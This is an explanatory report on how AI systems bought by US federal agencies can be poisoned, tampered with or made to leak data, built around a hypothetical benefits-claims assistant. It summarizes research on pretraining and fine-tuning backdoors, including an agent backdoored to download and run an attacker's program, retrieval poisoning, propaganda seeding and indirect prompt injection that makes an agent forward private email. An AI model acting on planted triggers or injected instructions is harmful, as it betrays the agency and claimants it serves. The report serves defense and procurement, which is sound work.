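# Data poisoning, tampering and unauthorized exposure in AI systems bought by US federal agencies

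## How agencies buy AI, and the three threats

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence to summarize medical records, match travelers' faces at airports, answer phone calls and draft paperwork. Private companies help build or run most of these systems. The company that sells a system has often built only part of it. The model comes from another developer, the computers belong to a cloud provider, some of the software is free code from the internet, and the model was trained on data from many sources that nobody at the agency has examined. An attacker can try to corrupt the system or steal from it at any of these points. The agency relies heavily on its contract to protect the parts it does not run itself.

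The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, counted 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies in its 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them. Government Executive reported a 105% rise from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total above 2,100. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies list. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began listing research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial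 Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, so actual use is higher than the count.

Brookings found that contractors had worked on about 63% of the roughly 1,600 systems whose entries describe their development, and on 72% of those in full deployment. These shares are rough because most entries don't include development details.

### A claims assistant

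Suppose a benefits agency hires an integrator, a company that assembles systems from other companies' parts, to build an assistant for answering claims. The integrator uses ordinary parts. It takes a large language model (a model that produces text) from an AI developer, runs it in a commercial cloud, adapts it using the agency's past letters to claimants, and connects it to a searchable index of agency policy. When a caseworker opens a claim, the assistant reads the file, finds the policy that applies and drafts a reply.

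Developers train a model by running software that processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The weights determine how the model responds, but nobody can reliably tell from looking at them what the model will do. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights but not the training data or training code.

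Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. The integrator fine-tunes the model on several years of agency letters so that its drafts have the right tone and format. This changes the model's weights, so anything in the letters, including mistakes and personal details, can affect the model.

In retrieval, a search program finds the passages in the policy index that best match a caseworker's question and gives them to the model to answer from, without changing the model's weights. The agency can therefore update the assistant's source material by replacing a document, with no retraining, and so can anyone else who gains write access to the index.

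An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a records system, that works through a task by acting, checking the result and acting again. The claims assistant becomes an agent if the agency lets it update case records or send letters itself. A caseworker might catch a corrupted draft, but an agent may send a corrupted letter before anyone reviews it.

### How the purchase works

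A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign for the government, awards the contract. The company that signs it is the prime contractor, which in the example is the integrator. Companies that the prime contractor hires for part of the work are subcontractors, and the agency has no contract with them. If the agency wants the model developer to keep records of its training data, it has to put that duty on the integrator and require the integrator to write it into the subcontract. This obligation to pass a clause down is called a flowdown. It works only if the next company agrees to the clause, and a developer with millions of other customers may offer the integrator only its standard terms.

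There can be many such companies. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a memorandum that the current administration has rescinded, listed data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers as separate kinds of supplier.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the common rules for buying, and agencies add their own supplements. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, has the GSAR, and the Defense Department has the DFARS. Since October 2026, the GSAR has included a clause on safeguarding data in large language models.

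The FAR is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began posting new text part by part, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it, according to the National Law Review. They did so by class deviation, an authorized departure from the published rules that an agency can use before formal rulemaking. The rulemaking opened on June 23, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, and OMB (2026) announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. A contract signed in late 2026 may therefore use text that differs from the codified FAR.

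AI often qualifies as a commercial product or service, which means roughly that the seller also offers it to the general public. Agencies can buy them through streamlined procedures, and executive orders since 2025 have pushed agencies to do so wherever practicable. Many purchases go through GSA's schedules, catalogs of preapproved vendors with prices already set. The agency gets the system sooner, but largely on the seller's usual terms.

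The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The sample is too small to generalize from, but the cases show how agencies can acquire AI without contract terms written for it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed a planning tool quickly, so they ordered it under an existing contract. That contract limited the terms they could add, and they found they could not require the vendor to test the tool after award. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it, which the vendor had offered as an extra and which met none of the agency's requirements.

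Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services, where the vendor supplies AI capabilities on an ongoing basis. An agency that buys this way may never hold a copy of the model's weights, and the vendor can change the model. The Defense Department also uses "other transaction" agreements, which are generally not subject to the FAR. In July 2025 it awarded four of them to leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. If a protective clause exists only in the FAR, the parties have to negotiate it into such an agreement.

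### Where the threats enter

Data poisoning is planting or changing data that an AI system learns from or consults, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Adversarial tampering is deliberately altering a model, its software or its inputs to change what the system does. Both damage integrity, the assurance that a system and its data are what their owners intended. Unauthorized exposure damages confidentiality. It occurs when government data, or the model itself, is stolen or disclosed to someone not entitled to it, whether by attack or by mistake.

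The claims assistant can be poisoned before the agency considers buying anything. The developer's training data came largely from the public web, where strangers publish and edit pages, and only the developer controlled which data to collect and how to filter it. NSA, CISA and partner agencies in the US and allied countries (2025) warn that bad data can also compromise later models built on the one that learned from it. Many agencies also use the same products. Government Executive reported 102 inventory entries that use some version of Microsoft's Copilot.

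The model then reaches the integrator, either as files or as a service that the developer runs. Anyone who can alter the files, or the software packages that run them, can tamper with the assistant. If the developer hosts the model, it controls this step. If the model is open-weight, the integrator chooses which copy to download and whether to check it against the original. Outside programmers, some of them volunteers, maintain much of the software that runs it.

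The cloud provider's machines store the model's weights, the caseworkers' questions and the drafts the model writes in response. Exposure is the main worry here. It can result from a stolen password or a storage folder with the wrong permissions, so it may require no knowledge of AI. The provider secures the machines, and the integrator configures what runs on them.

Fine-tuning creates risks of both poisoning and exposure. An insider can poison the model by adding altered letters to the dataset. Genuine letters contain names, diagnoses and payment details, which the model may later repeat to the wrong person. The integrator does the fine-tuning, but the letters belong to the agency and are probably the only training data it can inspect before anyone uses them.

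Anyone who can add or edit documents in the policy index can poison it, and the agency and the integrator decide who has that access. Claimants' files come from outsiders by design, so the agency and the integrator cannot restrict who writes them. A claimant can upload a document containing text that the model follows as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, tampers with the system's inputs but leaves the model and the software unchanged. The agency cannot stop people from filing claims, but it can limit what data the assistant can access and what actions it can take while processing one.

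Developers keep updating commercial models, so an attacker gets more than one chance to target the early links in the chain, and an agency that checks a model in January learns little about its replacement in March. The agency has the most control over the letters, the index and the assistant's permissions, and the least over the training data and the weights, which are handled by companies it has no direct contract with.

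### How Congress and NIST divide the same ground

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization law, requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires and lists seven subjects for it to cover. Three match the threats above, and the other four concern management matters such as staff, training and monitoring. The section doesn't define the three threats, but its definition of the covered technology includes model weights and development data as well as finished systems.

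The fullest public classification of these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. For systems that generate text or images, it lists four goals: breaking availability, so that users cannot get timely service; violating integrity; compromising privacy; and enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on a system's output. It treats supply-chain attacks as a further class, defined by how the attacker gets in, so they can serve different goals.

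| Threat | Property damaged | Item in section 1513 | Closest classes in NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Integrity | Supply-chain risks, including data poisoning | Data poisoning, including targeted and backdoor poisoning |
| Adversarial tampering | Integrity | Adversarial tampering with AI systems | Model poisoning, evasion, prompt injection |
| Unauthorized exposure | Confidentiality | Unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data | Privacy compromise, including extraction of training data, prompts or the model |

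The match is inexact in several places. Vassilev and colleagues list some techniques under more than one goal because the same technique can do different kinds of harm. Hidden text in a claimant's upload might push the assistant toward approving the claim, or get it to include another claimant's address in its reply. Both are tampering, and disclosing the address is also unauthorized exposure.

Sources classify a false document in the policy index differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for training data and link control over documents that a model takes in during use to indirect prompt injection. NSA, CISA and partner agencies count the data used to build and operate a system as part of its supply chain. The broader usage suits a buyer better because a planted policy document misleads a caseworker just as well as a planted training example does, and is easier for the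 agency to prevent.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. An attacker can create one through poisoning, by planting training examples, or through tampering, by altering the weights directly. An agency that receives the finished model would have trouble telling which had happened.

"Privacy" in the NIST taxonomy covers what security specialists more often call confidentiality, including the secrecy of a model's weights. In another respect it is narrower than exposure, because Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the computers that host a model to other taxonomies and do not deal with accidents. Their scheme therefore excludes the stolen password and the misconfigured storage folder, both of which Section 1513 covers under "unintended exposure or theft." An attack that only makes the claims assistant very slow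 is an availability attack in the NIST taxonomy and is not one of the three threats, even if poisoned data caused the slowdown.

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary guidance that contractors must follow only if a contract or regulation requires it.

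## How training data is poisoned

The model behind the claims assistant goes through three rounds of training. In the first, called pretraining, the developer trains the model largely on web text. In the second, called post-training, the developer uses smaller and mostly private datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The integrator then fine-tunes it on the agency's letters.

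### What a poisoned example does to a model

In pretraining, software feeds the model a passage, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. If attackers have poisoned a share ε of the data, training minimizes a weighted sum, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write in this form:

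total loss = (1 − ε) × (loss on clean text) + ε × (loss on poisoned text)

The software treats both terms alike. It lowers the loss on planted gibberish in the same way as on an encyclopedia article.

Even when poisoned documents make up only a millionth of the training data (ε = 10⁻⁶), they can matter a great deal if they share a trigger, such as an odd string of characters that clean text never contains. Because the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, no clean document trains the model to predict something else after it. The model can therefore learn the planted response, called a backdoor, alongside its normal behavior.

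Light poisoning also does little damage to normal performance. A well-trained model sits near a minimum of the clean loss, where small shifts in the weights barely change that loss. Halder and colleagues prove that, if the losses are smooth around that minimum, poisoning a fraction ε of the data moves the weights in proportion to ε but raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε². If ε is one in a thousand, ε² is one in a million. In their pretraining runs, the damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. The theory explains why ordinary test scores can miss light poisoning, but it doesn't reliably predict the amount of damage.

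A targeted falsehood is a false claim, for example about a drug or an appeal deadline, that the attacker wants the model to repeat whenever the subject comes up. It needs no trigger. Here clean documents on the same subject do counteract the poison, so the attacker has to outweigh them or choose a subject on which little has been written. General degradation, the harm that Halder and colleagues measured, makes the model worse at predicting all text. It takes more poison than a backdoor, and a developer's routine checks are more likely to reveal it.

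The evidence for these attacks comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately poisoned models. This research includes no confirmed case of poisoned training data in a federal system, but it cannot rule one out because it does not track real incidents. A real case could also go unnoticed, because a backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger and agencies rarely see the data their models were trained on.

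### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained 72 models in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

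The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The standard training runs used about 20 tokens for each weight in the model, so the number of poisoned documents can be converted to a percentage of the training data. The last two columns of the table show how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on that percentage.

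| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 155,000 |

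The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were still enough to backdoor it. This would be expected if clean text never contradicts the trigger. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

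The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor may not apply to every commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the leading models are probably much larger. The backdoors planted in pretraining produced gibberish or German, which is very different from a behavior such as leaking a file. The researchers also did not put the models through realistic post-training. In a simplified version, they trained the 6.9-billion-weight model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training corrected the behavior they had planted, and a developer's safety training would do that only for harms it already covers.

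A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behavior planted during pretraining would survive post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behavior was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. After the clean training, when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent issued that command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in text attached to an unrelated task, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general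 benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

The file path is the more worrying trigger because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it. The victim's own computer supplies it during normal work. At a benefits agency, a form number or the name of a case-management system might also work as a trigger, though nobody has tested those.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this attack used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed in the 2025 attack. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not try the file-path trigger at that level. So a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, at least in small models, but it is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant one in a commercial model. Larger models may be easier to backdoor. With the file-path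 trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

### Planting a false claim

In the best-known experiment on targeted falsehoods, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They began with fairly heavy poisoning, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on one of three topics, according to TechSpot. The resulting models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation did not cover.

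When the researchers reduced the share of replaced training tokens to only 0.001%, the models were still more likely than clean ones to repeat medical errors, but scored just as well on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful responses to adversarial prompts. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but that figure presumably includes mistakes a clean model would also have made, so the increase is a better measure of the poisoning's effect.

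That effect is modest compared with a backdoor that turns the whole output to gibberish, even though the misinformation made up about six times as large a share of the data as the 250 documents did in the 13-billion-weight model. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but a smaller effect is what one would expect when the data also contains accurate documents on the same subject. Even a small effect could be serious for a benefits agency, because the error would appear in ordinary drafts, with no odd trigger to make a caseworker suspicious.

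Alber and colleagues also built a defense that works without finding the poisoned training data. It compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, according to the review, so nearly one in five of its alarms was false. An agency could do something similar with its eligibility rules, but someone would have to turn them into a database and keep it current.

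### Getting poison into the collection

These experiments started with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed how an outsider could put it there. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages themselves. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and change what the next developer downloads. NSA, CISA and partner agencies estimate that buying enough domains for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for some datasets.

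Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its text twice a month on a known schedule. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

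Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training collection, however, and developers discard most of what they gather from the rest of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would reach the training data. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. When they replaced real comments in the archive with their own text, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the replacements. About 5.5% of those pages then passed an open developer's filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of pages could carry a planted comment into the training data.

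At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The real number could be higher, because they posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate leaves out spam controls that don't show in an archived page, and because other developers filter differently. The researchers also tried online advertisements, which failed completely because the ad text never reached the extracted page.

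Planted text can also lose most of its effect during later training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model's preference for the favored company rose by 19 percentage points. After clean instruction training, only 2.6 points remained. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors. The experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has established why the results differ. One possibility is that clean post-training often involves the kinds of judgment a planted preference affects, but never includes a backdoor's trigger and so doesn't correct the response to it.

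### Poisoning the agency's letters

In fine-tuning, the integrator assembles a much smaller dataset and knows where it came from. Fewer people can therefore tamper with it: agency staff who write or export the letters, the integrator's engineers, employees of any subcontractor that cleans or labels the data, and anyone who breaks into the storage. Claimants also have a little influence if the letters quote their statements. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

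Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes few examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. For every set size, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger. The number depended on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each example moves the weights, and ranged from 20 to 90 in the smallest set. The researchers also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, so that it complied with dangerous requests that included the trigger and refused them otherwise. Adding a hundred times as much clean data made little difference.

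Suppose the claims assistant's integrator fine-tunes it on 50,000 letters, and someone has altered 90 of them to teach the assistant to recommend approval when it sees a particular clinic's name. A reviewer who reads 500 letters chosen at random has about a 40% chance of seeing none of the altered ones, which make up 0.18% of the set. Even a reviewer who does see one may find nothing wrong with it, because benefits agencies routinely send letters approving claims.

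Researchers disagree about whether later training removes a backdoor from a model. Souly and colleagues cut the success rate of their German backdoor to below 30% with about 100 corrective examples, and a long run of clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the harmful one in Llama. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which proposes a defense, says that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. Rather than repair the model, an integrator can more simply fine-tune the original again on clean letters. That works only if the fault lies in the letters and the integrator has kept both the original model and a reliable copy of the data. A developer with poisoned pretraining data may have to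 repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of building the model.

### Training data written by another model

An integrator that is short of suitable letters may ask another model to write some, or to rewrite real letters without the names. Training on these letters can introduce unwanted behavior in a less obvious way. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it produce unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

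The original subliminal learning effect almost vanished when the teacher and student came from different model families, which made it look less dangerous to buyers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. That would not reassure an agency much, since an integrator on a budget might well use LoRA.

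In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred a related effect between model families. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favor it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but student models trained on them learned both to be brief and to admire the target. After training on answers from Gemma, a Google model, GPT-4.1 named Reagan about 80% of the time when asked in many different ways to name a favorite. A student trained on clean answers almost never did.

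The researchers then tried 11 defenses on the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. A filter model given exact details of how the attack worked and whom it favored removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples across the targets. When another model reworded every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time.

The attacker needs a large share of the dataset. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, and in further tests Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, which may be because, without a trigger, clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. A few odd letters would probably not pass on a preference to the claims assistant in this way.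 The risk arises if one outside model writes or rewrites most of the training set, so the identity of that model is worth recording.

### What defenses at this stage miss

Developers already filter web text, mainly to remove junk. Quality filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment can get through if it appears below a respectable article. Filters designed to detect poison do better against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested theirs on a known backdoor dataset, and it caught every example containing the strange trigger word. But a defender has to catch nearly all of the poison. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw data, a filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250.

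Attackers can also write poisoned documents that are hard to filter out. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger with ordinary technical prose that described the trigger and the command as a routine fact. With the file-path trigger, the prose, which is harder to filter, succeeded on 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, takes little compute and stops an attacker from pasting the same page thousands of times. However, it had no effect on how much poisoned text survived in tests by Graf and colleagues, and attackers can easily evade it by varying their wording. Rewriting the training text with another model removes more. In the same study, it erased gibberish and repeated instructions, whose effect depends on exact wording, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept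 their meaning. A model that preserves a document's meaning when rewriting it will generally preserve any false statements in it.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the publisher of a dataset lists a hash for each item, a developer can detect when someone has bought an expired domain and replaced its contents. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend this check at every download. A hash cannot show that the content was sound when the publisher computed the hash, so the check would miss the Wikipedia edit made just before the snapshot, or a letter that an insider altered before the agency exported the archive.

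Source records have a similar limit. The joint guidance recommends a log that nobody can rewrite, in which each person who changes the data signs the change. Such a log deters insiders and, once someone finds a problem, lets the integrator trace and remove everything from the same source. For web text, the log can show which site a page came from but not who wrote a comment on that page. The guidance also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier that has never checked for poison can honestly certify this, because the certification covers only known material.

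These checks are more useful for the agency's letters than for the public web, because the agency holds an independent copy. The agency can hash the archive at handover, and the integrator can confirm the hash just before training. Either of them can also use software to compare every letter in the training set, rather than a sample of 500, with the copy in the agency's case system. That would expose letters that someone altered or invented after export, but not letters that were already fraudulent when the agency sent them, or anything planted in pretraining. Since no one can be certain that data is clean, Hu and colleagues regard controls on the finished agent, such as limiting its permissions and having a person confirm risky commands before they run, as the more practical defense.

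## How a deployed system is manipulated through what it reads

Once in service, the claims assistant reads new material every day, including passages from the policy index, claimants' files, and perhaps web pages and its own notes from earlier cases. An attacker who controls some of that material can change what the assistant writes or does without altering its weights. This usually takes less access than poisoning a training set.

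### Planting a document in the policy index

To build the index, software cuts each policy document into passages and runs them through an encoder, a small model that converts text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Developers train the encoder so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a caseworker asks a question, the search program converts the question into a vector too and scores every passage against it, commonly with this formula:

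score = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

Here q is the question's vector and t is the passage's. A score near 1 means a close match. The program gives the model only the few passages that score highest. The score measures only how close the passage's subject is to the question's, so a passage with a false appeal deadline can score as high as one with the true deadline.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first systematic attack on this design. A planted passage must score high enough for the program to fetch it and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, because a passage that merely repeats the question will be fetched but contains no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the falsehood. They assumed an attacker who could add passages but could not read the database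 or query the model. With five planted passages per question in a database of 2,681,468 texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

The size of the database offered almost no protection, because the search program discards everything except the top few matches. The competition among those few matters much more. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those fetched, and proposes an attack that needs just one. Its planted passage discredits the competing sources, for instance by presenting itself as the latest data. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that two versions of this attack succeeded 95% and 97% of the time in the original experiments. A benefits agency is especially exposed to this attack because its policies do supersede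 one another, and a good assistant should prefer the newest.

Those rates come from trivia-style questions and vary by model. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) summarizes a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defenses as finding retrieval systems broadly susceptible. However, *Architecture Matters* notes that systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted markedly better than others in the same benchmark.

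### What retrieval defenses achieve

TrustRAG, one of the better-known defenses, first looks for patterns of meaning typical of planted texts and then draws on what the model learned in training, according to *PRA-RAG* (2026). *PRA-RAG* instead offers a method with a mathematical guarantee. Such guarantees generally assume a limit on how many of the fetched passages the attacker controls.

Developers usually report how many attacks these defenses stop. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that this number can be misleading. In its test, an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 100 questions, with one planted passage per question. Without a defense, 60 answers contained the attacker's false claim. With TrustRAG, the total was still 60, because the claim was gone from 20 of those answers but appeared in 20 others that had not contained it before.

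The researchers read those 40 answers. Sixteen of the 20 removals were genuine, but only six of the 20 additions were. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. When the researchers had a second model judge whether each answer endorsed the falsehood, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. So the defense worked fairly well, but the usual way of scoring it did not show this.

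Two other results should worry a buyer more. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements of the false claim rose from 35 to 61. Such an instruction is the easiest defense to add, and an integrator might well choose it. They also tested a detector that looks for suspicious retrieval scores, which caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was planted and none when five were, probably because nothing stands out once most of the passages are planted. A vendor's claim to block some percentage of poisoning attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also states how it counted a success, how many passages the attacker planted, and how the defense affected answers to ordinary questions.

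### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, but few people read it. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reported. The American Sunlight Project warned in a February 2025 report that the network's real audience appeared to be chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming." If it works, it is retrieval poisoning on the open web and perhaps also training-data poisoning.

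In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two cities, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third of the 34 presented the Pravda material as one side of "conflicting reports."

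Almost all the citations came from narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had never covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false.

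The lower figure looks more reliable as an estimate of how often chatbots endorsed these claims. Ten of the 13 questions were narrow, including five taken from NewsGuard, so the 5% result did not come from asking easy questions. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is a small study that its authors call preliminary. They collected all the answers on one day in April 2025, and one chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supported false claims 13.5% of the time. The study also does not settle whether anyone is grooming chatbots on purpose. A data void explains how a false page reaches an answer, but the researchers acknowledge that a propagandist can seek out voids or create them, and Lawfare argues that both happen.

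The distinction hardly matters for an agency. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded when planted passages outnumbered correct ones among those retrieved, and in a void there may be no correct passages. Caseworkers often ask about matters that get little coverage outside the agency's own pages, such as which documents a program accepts as proof of residence. An assistant that searches the open web for these answers is often working in a void.

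### Why models follow instructions in documents

A false document gives the model bad material to answer from, but prompt injection goes further and gives it instructions. Before the claims assistant writes anything, software joins the integrator's standing instructions, the caseworker's question, the policy passages and the claimant's file into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to instructions from the operator and the user, but that priority is only a learned tendency. The same weights process every token, and no mechanism inside the model prevents it from treating a sentence in a claimant's medical report as a command. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions." A conventional database can receive commands and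 data through separate channels, so it never runs the data as a command.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, for example to make an agency's public chatbot ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the system will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The same email can work on every agent that summarizes an inbox containing it.

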